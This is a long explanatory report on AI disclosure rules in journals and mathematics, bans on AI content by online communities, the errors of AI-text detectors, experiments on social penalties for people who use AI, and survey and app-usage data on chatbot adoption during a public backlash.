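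The study is also a weak test of disclosure rules, because He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy. A journal that introduced a policy in December 2024 counts as having had it in 2023, and a new rule takes months to affect published papers. He and Bu accept that their results "do not necessarily imply that the policies are ineffective". Researchers could now run a better study by comparing each journal before and after it adopted a rule, since nearly 800 of these journals added a disclosure requirement between January and October 2025.

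### How large the gap really is

The ratio of 40 to one overstates how often authors broke a rule, because some journals had no rule and others exempt light editing. He and Bu also counted only disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, whereas some journals collect them in cover letters or submission forms that readers never see. The editors' letter *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions* reports disclosure in up to 6% of the papers sent to that group of medical journals, and in 5.7% of those sent to 49 BMJ journals in 2024. The gap between use and disclosure is smaller still in surveys. A table in Caparelli Piochi's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* includes a 2023 survey of 416 researchers in which 37% reported using AI for manuscripts and 14% reported disclosing it.

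However, He and Bu probably underestimated AI use. A ratio of 40 to one and a disclosure rate of 0.43% imply that about 17% of papers showed signs of AI in early 2025. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives much higher estimates for biomedical papers, 77% for 2025 as a whole and 89% for that December.

Holzwarth and colleagues explain the difference with the word "these". It appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from the trend before ChatGPT. Earlier studies treated this 17-point gap as the minimum share of abstracts written with AI help. But the gap misses AI-assisted abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Dividing the 17 points by the 67% of abstracts that would not otherwise have contained the word raises the minimum to 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then looked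 for abstracts or papers containing at least one word from a long list of similar words, which raised the minimum further. When they tested the method on simulated papers, it came within two percentage points of the true share.

The 89% includes papers in which an LLM only polished a few sentences. The method also assumes that without LLMs, people's vocabulary would have kept changing as it did before 2023. The estimate is too high if scientists have started to imitate chatbots in their own writing, and too low if they have learned to avoid words like "delve". Even so, AI help with writing has become normal in biomedicine. In 2025, 37% of papers from countries where most people are native English speakers used it, compared with 72% from the rest of the world. A journal that managed to stop it would therefore mostly burden people writing in a second language.

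### Why authors keep quiet

Staiman has trained more than 30,000 researchers in the use of AI, and often asks them why they don't declare it. Their main reason is fear that an editor or reviewer will hold it against them, and laboratory experiments suggest that this fear is reasonable. Many also don't know which uses count. One young researcher said he doesn't report using AI for a task he could have done himself. Others don't notice that they are using AI, because Microsoft has built it into their search and email.

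Some authors pay to hide their use of AI. Staiman's company is receiving a surge of requests to "de-AI" texts, which means rewriting them so that editors won't suspect a chatbot was used and detectors won't flag it. In these cases the rule has created extra work without changing the use of AI.

In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Bu tells Bradford that researchers are "voting with their keyboards". He and his co-author describe researchers' failure to disclose AI use as partly caution while norms are unsettled. Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, disagrees, saying "I would describe it as a lie." He compares it to hiding a conflict of interest, and wants publishers to drop vague exemptions such as "light editing" and retract papers with clear misuse more quickly. His proposal hasn't been properly tested, since few journals check for undisclosed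 use. If it worked, authors would probably become more honest about using AI before they used it less.

### Why mathematicians disclose more

Disclosure of AI use in mathematics papers rose steeply during 2026. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* tracked papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. For a smaller count, *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, checked by hand all 152 new papers in two branches of mathematics from one week in September. Of these, 53 disclosed using AI for the mathematics itself and eight only for language, typesetting or figures. Six stated that no AI was used, and the other 85 had no statement. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported in November that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions.

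| Papers | Period | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, leading journals (He and Bu) | Early 2025 | 0.43% |
| Mathematics preprints (Abrishami) | April 2026 | 4% |
| Mathematics preprints (Abrishami) | August 2026 | 25% |
| Two branches of mathematics (De Bie) | September 2026 | 40% |
| New mathematics papers (Quanta Magazine) | Late November 2026 | About half |

The difference is partly because He and Bu's count of disclosures ends in early 2025, and other fields have changed since then. Abrishami found in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge LLMs. The counts also used different methods, and they can't show how much of the rise comes from greater honesty rather than greater use.

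Mathematicians also have more to disclose. In most fields authors use LLMs mainly for prose, but in mathematics the models now help to find proofs, and 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. An author who hides such a contribution claims credit for an idea they didn't have. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found that computer scientists think disclosure matters more for research design and analysis than for writing. Admitting to AI use may also be less risky in mathematics, because readers can check the proof themselves.

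Professional norms probably helped too. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, whose recommendations include disclosure of AI use and stricter peer review, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. A large minority of authors were already including AI statements voluntarily when Springer told the board of De Bie's journal that it would require them with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

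None of this seems to have discouraged mathematicians from using AI, and disclosure may even make using it more respectable. Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure, and he discloses his own AI use at the top of his essay. De Bie asks authors who used no AI to say so, because he thinks AI use is becoming the norm, "whether we like it or not".

### Communities that reject AI work

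Wikipedia has one of the strictest rules. In August 2025, editors of the English edition agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual discussion if it showed obvious signs of unreviewed LLM output, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. In March 2026, they voted 44 to 2 to ban using LLMs to write or rewrite the substance of articles, according to Notabilias' *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026). Editors may still use a model to correct their own prose if they review the changes and the model adds no new content. The Ukrainian edition adopted a similar rule in May, with exceptions for proofreading and for translation by editors who know both languages, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

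English Wikipedia adopted its rule mainly because of invented citations. Judges have also punished lawyers for using them. An invented citation is harder to spot than a missing one because it looks fine until somebody tries to open the source. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June that newer models invent less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

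The effect of Wikipedia's rule is unknown. Before the rule existed, Creston Brooks and colleagues at Princeton estimated that AI had written about 5% of the English articles created in August 2024. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure since the vote. Deletion counts alone wouldn't measure the effect, because an editor who checks every citation and removes the chatbot's mannerisms is hard to catch.

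Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned ChatGPT answers within a week of the chatbot's launch. Its moderators said the answers looked good but were too often wrong, and that there were too many to check. In May 2023 the company that owns the site told moderators to stop removing posts merely because they suspected AI, saying they were accusing too many innocent people. Many moderators went on strike over the order, and the two sides reached an agreement that August.

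Even if perfectly enforced, Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers could not have stopped people from asking ChatGPT instead. In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT affected less.

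Several open-source software projects, which publish their code and accept improvements from volunteers, also refuse AI-generated code. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned it in April 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that simulates computer hardware, did the same in 2025 because contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the legal status of a model's output was unclear. These rules depend largely on contributors' honesty, because code has fewer telltale phrases than prose and a maintainer who receives a short, correct fix has little reason to ask where it came from.

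A project can discourage AI slop without having to detect it by removing the reward for submitting it. The maintainers of curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. In 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about a fifth of the reports were AI slop and that only about one in 20 described a real flaw. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. This reduced the incentive to submit worthless reports, whether people or machines wrote them, but it also ended payments to people who found real flaws.

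Others have made it harder to submit work, even for newcomers who have never used a chatbot. In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because LLMs had made such papers quick to write and its volunteers couldn't keep up. Since January 2026 first-time authors on arXiv have needed an established author's endorsement, and a university email address is no longer enough. A commenter at The Scholarly Kitchen objects that this is "more like the old boys club" than an open system.

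Music and game platforms also receive a lot of AI-generated material, though mostly from generators of sound and images, not LLMs. In January 2026, Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music made wholly or substantially with AI, and it asks users to report it. Deezer, a streaming service, allows such tracks but labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations. In November 2025 it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, over a third of all uploads. There was very little demand for them: they made up only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged most of those plays to be fraudulent.

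Steam, the largest shop for computer games, has become more permissive. In 2023 it rejected some games with AI-generated artwork because of doubts about copyright, but since January 2024 it has accepted most of them if the developer discloses the AI content to customers. Disclosure and use then grew together, as in mathematics, and by mid-2025 about a fifth of that year's new games disclosed AI content.

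### Detection errors and who bears them

A rule against AI text is only as fair as the method of identifying it. unslop (2026), which makes an AI-text detector, set it so that it wrongly flagged 0.4% of papers from before ChatGPT. The company reports that at this setting, the detector caught 85% of AI-written academic text and flagged about a third of new papers on arXiv.

Whether such a detector is accurate enough depends on how common AI text is. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers and AI wrote 300 of them. The detector would catch 255 of those and wrongly flag about three of the 700 papers written by people, so nearly every flag would be correct. But if AI wrote only ten of the 1,000 papers, the detector would catch eight or nine and wrongly flag four others, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. So if a ban made AI text rare, a larger share of the detector's flags would be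 wrong.

These figures come from a company with an interest in the result, and from a test on papers, not on short texts such as emails or forum answers. Holzwarth and colleagues cite studies that repeatedly found detectors inaccurate. Detectors also make errors more often on non-native English writers' work. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven early detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays AI-generated. Detectors have improved since, but He and Bu still list non-native speakers' language as a possible cause of false positives in their own estimates.

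People who use other kinds of software may also fall under suspicion. A reader with a disability commented below Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) that he had dictated to voice recognition software for years and would resent having it classed with ChatGPT.

Someone who used a chatbot can run the text through a detector before submitting it, or pay a company like Staiman's to rewrite it. An honest author has no reason to do either, and may find it impossible to prove they didn't use AI. Staiman advises publishers not to buy detectors, partly because most publishers allow AI help with writing anyway. Wikipedia's deletion rule handles this problem better, because a reference to a nonexistent book is a fault whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, but the rule misses people who use AI skilfully enough to avoid such faults.

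### Less slop is not the same as less use

A rule can reduce slop without reducing the use of LLMs. One commenter at The Scholarly Kitchen proposes that journals require references in a form that software can check automatically. This would mostly eliminate papers with invented sources, but authors could still use chatbots for everything else, and might use them to check the references.

Writing quality is also a poor guide to whether AI was involved. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) used a classifier to sort 69,209 articles on health informatics and concluded that LLM-assisted papers are not necessarily worse or less serious than others. An institution that rejects bad papers will therefore accept many that an LLM helped to write.

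In the autumn of 2025, while curl was still receiving slop, a researcher named Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible faults he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 corrections. By the spring of 2026, Stenberg said that slop had declined but that he was receiving more security reports than ever, and that many were very good. They still took up hours of his day.

If people object to AI text only because it is unreliable, their objection will weaken as models improve. For example, a rule based on invented citations has little justification once the citations are real. Objections to AI as such are more durable. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the aim of Wikipedia's volunteers as a "purely human-written corpus", which even a flawless model could not produce, and Bandcamp's musicians can object to AI songs on the same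 grounds. Such rules can preserve places where people write, compose or program without AI, if members want this enough to give up its help. Journals have mostly not asked their authors to do so, and evidence from biomedicine suggests that few would agree.

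## Experiments on how people treat those who use AI

Authors who hide their AI use from journals expect editors to think less of them for using it. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people impose this social penalty. In a typical experiment, all participants judge the same piece of work, but researchers tell only some of them that AI helped produce it. The researchers choose those participants at random, so a clear difference between the two groups' judgments comes from the mention of AI, not the quality of the work.

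### Competence and effort

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) describes four experiments with 4,439 people. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their methods and predictions in advance. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace (Dolan, *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 2025). They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used.

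The second experiment showed that these fears were realistic. In it, 1,215 people read about an employee who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the employee who used AI as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the others, so they objected to the use of AI rather than to getting help. The employee's age, gender and occupation varied across 384 descriptions and made no difference. But participants knew almost nothing else about the employee, and Reif accepts that the penalty may be weaker for someone known for hard work.

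In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to review a short piece of Python code that another engineer had supposedly written, with or without AI. The code was always the same, but reviewers who thought AI had helped rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. According to Machine Learning Times, the reviewers all worked for one company, so engineers elsewhere may judge differently.

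The engineers penalised women and older workers more severely, whereas Reif and her co-authors found no effect of gender or age. The difference may be because reviewers in a mostly male profession already doubt a woman's ability and treat her AI use as confirmation. Allwork.Space's *Identical AI-Generated Resumes Reveal Stark Bias Against Women Who Use AI* (2026) describes a test in which people judged the same AI-written CV under a woman's name and a man's. The reviewers' comments illustrate a double standard but don't measure its size. One reviewer doubted that "Emily" had the skills for the job, while another thought "James" had just needed some help.

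People also object more to some uses of AI than to others. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, with nearly 4,000 participants in Britain. Participants judged people most harshly for using AI to write personal messages, and much less harshly for using it for code or schedules. Everett's explanation is that people who use AI for a social task seem to others to care less about it. Better models wouldn't remove that objection, so disapproval of AI-written love letters may last longer than disapproval of AI-written code.

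### Pay

Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues tested whether lower esteem also means lower pay. In one of the 11 studies in *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), 303 people imagined hiring a graphic designer for about an hour's work on an advertisement. They offered an average of $47 if nobody mentioned AI and $33 if the designer had asked to use it. In another study, offers averaged $49 for a designer who worked alone, $54 for one who worked with another designer and $35 for one who used AI.

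Two of the studies used real money. Freelancers wrote short posts to promote a fictional coffee maker, and the researchers picked four of similar quality. Then 140 people acting as managers each divided a $1 bonus among the four writers, after seeing two of them, chosen at random, labeled as AI users. The supposed AI users got 35 cents between them and the other two got 65 cents. Another 505 managers each saw one post and could award up to $5. Those who believed the writer had used AI gave $2.28 on average, about 30% less than the $3.27 given when nobody had mentioned AI use.

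The participants cut pay because they thought AI users deserved less credit. This belief lowered a $100 bonus by about $27 when the bonus was customary, but by only about $17 when the designer's contract promised it. *The AI Penalty* (2026), a later version of the research covering 13 studies and 4,956 people, found that workers recover most of the lost pay if they keep control of the main creative contribution. People therefore seem to penalise handing over the core of the work more than merely using AI.

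### Paying to punish

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would give up their own money to punish someone for using an LLM, rather than just rate that person as lazy.

Their first group of participants counted emojis in five grids, earning a flat fee plus 20p for each correct count. Some could press a button to see an LLM's answer, which was always right. The researchers then gave 491 other people in Britain 40p each, which they could keep or spend on destroying a worker's £1 bonus. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, so destroying the whole bonus cost 20p, and the spender gained nothing.

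| Tasks done with the LLM | Share of bonus destroyed when the judge saw actual use | Share destroyed when the worker reported the use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Judges destroyed, on average, 36% of the bonus of workers who relied on the LLM for all five tasks. Some of this was spite unrelated to LLM use, because judges also destroyed about 10% of the bonuses of workers who had never had access to an LLM. Judges differed widely, and half of them destroyed no more than 20% of the bonus of a worker who relied fully on the LLM.

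People who claimed not to have used the LLM lost slightly more than people whose non-use the judges could see. Niszczota and Grützner attribute this to the judges' suspicion that some claims were false. If they are right, honest workers have less reason to abstain, because abstaining doesn't fully protect them. But the gap is less than 2p on a £1 bonus, and workers who claimed non-use did not lose significantly more than those without access. The workers had to state how much they had used the LLM, whereas people who hide AI use in real life can usually say nothing.

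The stakes were tiny. Destroying 36% of a bonus cost a judge about 7p, and only one of each judge's 13 decisions counted, so the expected cost per decision was about half a penny. The task was also trivial, and a worker who pressed the button every time had done almost nothing to earn the money. A lawyer who uses an LLM to draft a contract still has to know whether the contract is right, so colleagues might resent that use less.

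Punishment at work is usually less overt. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* found that people give less help to colleagues who work with AI because they see those colleagues as dependent on it.

### Whether visibility changes behaviour

A penalty for using AI can reduce its use only if people change their behavior to avoid the penalty. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested this on Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers. In July 2025, he hired 450 Americans for $10 each to spend about half an hour sorting 50 blurred pictures into categories such as "bear" or "bicycle". After each choice, the worker saw an AI system's recommendation and could switch to it. The system was an image classifier, not an LLM, and workers knew that it was right 85% of the time.

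All the workers knew that a human resources specialist would score them and that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay. A third learned that the specialist would see only how many pictures they got right. The others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist was instructed to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI, so in principle they had no reason to use it less.

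Workers whose use was visible still switched to the AI's answer about 14% less often, on 26.2% of pictures compared with 30.5% for workers whose use was private. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They took about two seconds longer over their own first choices without getting more of them right, and they were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the private group's switches in his data, that group's gain from AI fell to almost exactly the visible group's gain.

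Almog models the choice with a threshold. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever the AI is more likely to be right. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being right, and the worker expects each switch to lower the specialist's score by as much as a fifth of a correct answer would raise it. The worker will then switch only when less than 60% sure of the original choice:

switch if own confidence < AI's chance of being right − expected penalty

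A worker who is 70% sure keeps the original answer, although the AI's answer is the better bet.

Workers had good reason to expect a penalty for using AI. Almog later asked 93 of them, who had done the same job with the same AI, to score other workers' records, and paid them more if they favoured people who then did well. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a record's score by one point, but an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36, so three uses of AI lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

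Half of the workers whose AI use was visible were also reassured that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they avoided the AI just as much as the other half. Some later said that this had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

Almog also let workers choose one strength for the public feedback on their profiles. Confidence in their own judgment was the choice of 12% of workers whose AI use was private and 26% of those who expected the feedback to reveal it. He concludes that people fear AI use makes them look unsure of themselves. This part of the study is less convincing because he had just reminded the second group that heavy AI use might worry employers. About 30% of that group asked him to leave their AI use out of the feedback, and he left it out for everyone.

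This experiment is the best evidence so far that expected disapproval can make people use AI less, but use fell by only about one-seventh. Almog thinks the effect would be larger in real workplaces, because managers there judge people on vaguer criteria than accuracy. But the effect on LLM use could be smaller. His workers had to answer every question themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation, so the AI improved their results but saved them no work. Someone who would lose an hour by giving up an LLM has a stronger reason to put up with disapproval.

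Evidence from a large technology company suggests that engineers avoid AI for similar reasons. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) describes a study of records from 28,698 engineers during 2024. The company had installed an AI coding assistant on all their machines and promoted it, but take-up stayed low and uneven. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Competence penalty*, the researchers blame a fear of looking less capable, especially among women and older workers. Records of use don't show why engineers avoided the assistant, though. Some may have found it unhelpful, and others could have used a different chatbot that the company's records didn't cover.

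### Giving up AI or hiding it

Almog's workers couldn't hide their AI use because the website recorded every switch. The only way to look less dependent on AI was to use it less. Most people who use a chatbot to write something can also choose not to mention it.

The prices that people offered the imaginary graphic designer show how tempting this is. Suppose AI cuts the designer's one-hour job to 30 minutes.

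| What the designer does | Payment | Time | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | $47 | 60 minutes | $47 |
| Uses AI openly | $33 | 30 minutes | $66 |
| Uses AI secretly | $47 | 30 minutes | $94 |

Even using AI openly pays better than abstaining if it saves more than about 18 minutes. A heavier penalty would make open use unprofitable, but secret use would stay as profitable as before unless clients could detect it. Abstaining is the best choice only if discovery is likely and costs the designer much more than $14, for example by driving away future clients.

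Andras Molnar, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, studied whether people suspect AI use in ordinary emails, text messages and social media profiles. They rarely do, according to the university's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, so those who use AI this way are often unlikely to be found out. Teachers are far more suspicious, and sometimes suspect students who wrote every word themselves.

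*Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students, most of whom hid their AI use from classmates and instructors. Some dimmed their screens when other people were near. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or people who already used AI openly. So few interviews can't establish how common such hiding is, but they show that shame can lead to it even in a field where AI is useful and widely available.

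Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas tried to measure how much students hide their AI use by anonymously surveying 338 undergraduates. According to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*, about 60% of the students said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. If everyone had answered honestly and judged their peers correctly, the two figures would have been roughly equal. In a second survey, students mostly attributed the gap to shame and fear of seeming unable to do the work.

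The Hechinger Report notes that students may instead have overestimated how many others use AI, because they constantly see and hear about it. If so, publishing the true figure could reduce use by relieving the pressure to keep up. Some American colleges tried this with binge drinking, and the number of students who reported drinking heavily declined. But if the true figure is close to 90%, publishing it would make AI use look more normal than students' reports of their own use do.

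A list experiment avoids the need to guess about other people. Researchers give half of the participants a few harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one, and everyone says only how many are true of them. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people did the sensitive thing, but no individual has had to admit it. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found almost three times as much cheating with AI as they did by asking directly. These students had reason to fear punishment as well as disapproval, so shame can't explain the whole gap.

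The norm against using AI leads people to hide their use, which also weakens the norm, since people can't disapprove of use they don't know about. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of office workers, warns of "organisational silences", in which nobody voices concerns about AI or shares what they know about it. Employees at a company might then strongly object to LLMs in private and also use them heavily, without their managers noticing either.

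### Whether the penalty fades

How much people penalize AI users depends partly on how often they use AI themselves. In the third experiment by Reif and her co-authors, 1,718 people acting as managers chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. Their own pay depended on how well the chosen candidate had done on a task. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick the non-user, while managers who used it often were more likely to pick the daily user. Niszczota and Grützner similarly found that the more often judges used LLMs, the less their punishment rose with a worker's use.

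If using AI makes people more tolerant of it, the penalty will shrink as AI spreads. For example, if clients who don't use AI paid the designer $14 less for using it, and clients who do use it paid full price, the designer would lose $11.20 on average when a fifth of clients use AI and $2.80 when four-fifths do. If AI use fell for some other reason, the penalty could grow and push use down further.

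None of these experiments shows that using AI makes people more tolerant of others who use it. People who like AI probably both use it more and judge its users more kindly. The workers in Almog's study penalised AI use even though they had just relied on AI themselves.

The penalty also depends on the task. In Reif and her co-authors' last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. They judged AI users less suitable for the manual task but slightly more suitable for the digital one. As people come to see more tasks as suitable for AI, they may penalise fewer uses of it.

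Widespread use of AI has not ended the penalty for using it. In spring 2026, the software company Atlassian ran an experiment with 961 American office workers, described in *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*. They all read the same email summarising a business proposal, and some also saw a note that the writer had used AI. Those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for an important project. In a separate survey that spring, 94% of American office workers said they had used AI in the past month, so most of those who penalised the writer had probably used it themselves.

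Atlassian also reports that people rated the writer who disclosed AI use as "10x lazier", but such a ratio can be very large if hardly anyone calls the other writer lazy. Explaining the reason for using AI helped a little. When the writer said it was to support the team and client, 51% of judges would recommend the writer, compared with 43% when the reason was to save time. Writers who didn't mention AI still did better than either group.

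In workplaces that celebrate AI, the laziness penalty almost vanished, and judges rated people who were open about using AI as more efficient than people who didn't mention using it. Approval from managers and colleagues may therefore matter more than how many people use AI. But the participants described their own workplaces, and people who choose to work at enthusiastic companies may have judged AI users kindly anyway. Atlassian also sells software with AI features, so it benefits if employers celebrate AI. A better test would have a company promote AI in randomly chosen offices and compare the penalty there with the penalty in its other offices.

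Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed recruiters pairs of invented candidates with randomly varied CVs. In the revised version of the paper, they report results from 1,725 recruiters in Britain, the United States and Germany. Listing AI skills raised the chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points for graphic designers, office assistants and software engineers. In experiments on pay, however, people offered graphic designers who used AI about 30% less.

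These results don't necessarily conflict. A recruiter wants someone who will produce a lot of good work, while a client who pays for a single advertisement is partly rewarding the effort behind it. A designer could sensibly list AI skills on a CV and then not mention AI when delivering the work. Such disapproval would encourage people to learn to use AI and keep quiet about it.

In some companies, people now face disapproval for refusing to use AI rather than for using it. Molly Sands, who runs the Atlassian research group, says that if you don't use AI at all in the technology industry, "you're the one who has to explain yourself". An employee there who dislikes LLMs may use them to avoid disapproval, which is also why a student elsewhere hides using them.

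## Surveys and usage records during the public backlash

In the United States, hostility to AI and use of it have grown together. If social disapproval were driving people away from LLMs, surveys would show fewer users and app records would show less use. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024. But 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one.

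Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. In 2026 it asked whether people ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would count as a user under the old wording but probably not under the new one, so the real growth may be larger than 16 percentage points.

An older Pew question also shows growth, but it is a worse measure because the answers depend partly on what people count as AI. In February 2026, 36% of adults thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, up from 27% in August 2024, according to Gottfried and colleagues. But that share had fallen from about 28% to 22% between December 2022 and February 2024, even though ChatGPT was spreading at the time.

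### Disliking AI and using it

Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of chatbots and the most pessimistic about AI.

| Group of US adults | Use chatbots | Expect AI to harm society | Expect AI to benefit society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 14% |
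| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 23% |

Opinion about AI is a poor predictor of who uses it. Young adults use chatbots as often as people with high incomes do, but are much more pessimistic about them. Across income groups, however, use and approval rise together.

Anger about AI also rose by about 40% in a year among Generation Z, according to a Gallup poll cited by Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo. That is a relative increase, as in a hypothetical rise from 20% to 28% of respondents.

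Much of the gap between opinion and use arises because Pew asked people about society, but they decide whether to use a chatbot by what it does for them. Only 31% expected AI to harm them personally. Three in ten adults (about three-fifths of those who use chatbots) said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% of adults said chatbots hurt it. An office worker can, without contradiction, fear that AI will destroy jobs and still use it to save an hour. Many of the parents Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed were in a similar position when choosing for their children.

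Polls about the speed of AI are even less informative about its use, because they measure opinions about progress. In Pew's survey, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, put the figure at 64%, with majorities in both parties.

People in some other countries view AI much more favorably. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and still found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A backlash confined to Europe and North America would not affect most of the world's potential users.

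Britain looks more like the United States. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) describes a June survey of 2,055 British adults. Attitudes to AI had become more negative over three years, and many respondents were deliberately limiting their use. Generation Z used AI more regularly than older people, but was also more likely to limit its use and to see more risks than benefits. TechRadar's *It's not just you* describes another British poll, in which nearly half of respondents wished they could make generative AI disappear.

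People can limit their use of AI without reducing it. A student who refuses to let a chatbot write her essays may still ask it questions every evening and use it more than she did last year. The British survey is good evidence that people want boundaries, but to show that total use is falling, researchers would have to ask the same people how much they used AI at two different times, or measure it.

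### Why half of Americans abstain

*Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the reasons given by the 51% of adults who never use a chatbot. Very few say they are afraid of what others think, though the experiments on social penalties might suggest that they are.

| Reason | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
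| Worried about how companies will use their personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust the answers to be accurate | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

The figure in the last row is probably somewhat too low, because people may not like to admit that they care about others' opinions. Fear of judgment also affects only those who would otherwise want to use a chatbot, and most of the non-users surveyed don't want to. Disapproval may have more effect on existing users, whom a survey of non-users leaves out. They can cut back or hide their use, as Almog's freelancers and many students did.

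Two of the main reasons people avoid chatbots could weaken as companies and governments respond to them. Stronger privacy rules and more accurate models would make chatbots more attractive to these people, so regulation like Italy's might increase use.

Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start using chatbots within a year, including 40% who said they were not at all likely to. Only 5% thought it very or extremely likely. If all of that 5% started and nobody stopped, the share of adults who use chatbots would rise from 49% to about 52%. If those who thought it somewhat likely also started, it would reach about 60%. The number of American users may soon grow more slowly simply because most Americans who are willing to use chatbots already do.

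### What usage records show

People misremember how often they use a product, and some hide their use, so records from phones and websites are a useful check on surveys. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, found that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly app users in May 2026. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that this was 62% more than a year earlier. Over the same year, Claude's users increased by 640% and Meta AI's by 973%. A Sensor Tower analyst quoted by TechRound said that negative sentiment was "undeniably growing" while people relied more on these apps.

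The time people spend in AI apps has grown even faster than ChatGPT's audience. 凤凰网科技's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese report on Sensor Tower's data, says people spent 17.2 billion hours in these apps in the first half of 2025 and were on course for about 36 billion in the first half of 2026. The money they spent in the apps more than doubled, from $1.83 billion to over $4.2 billion.

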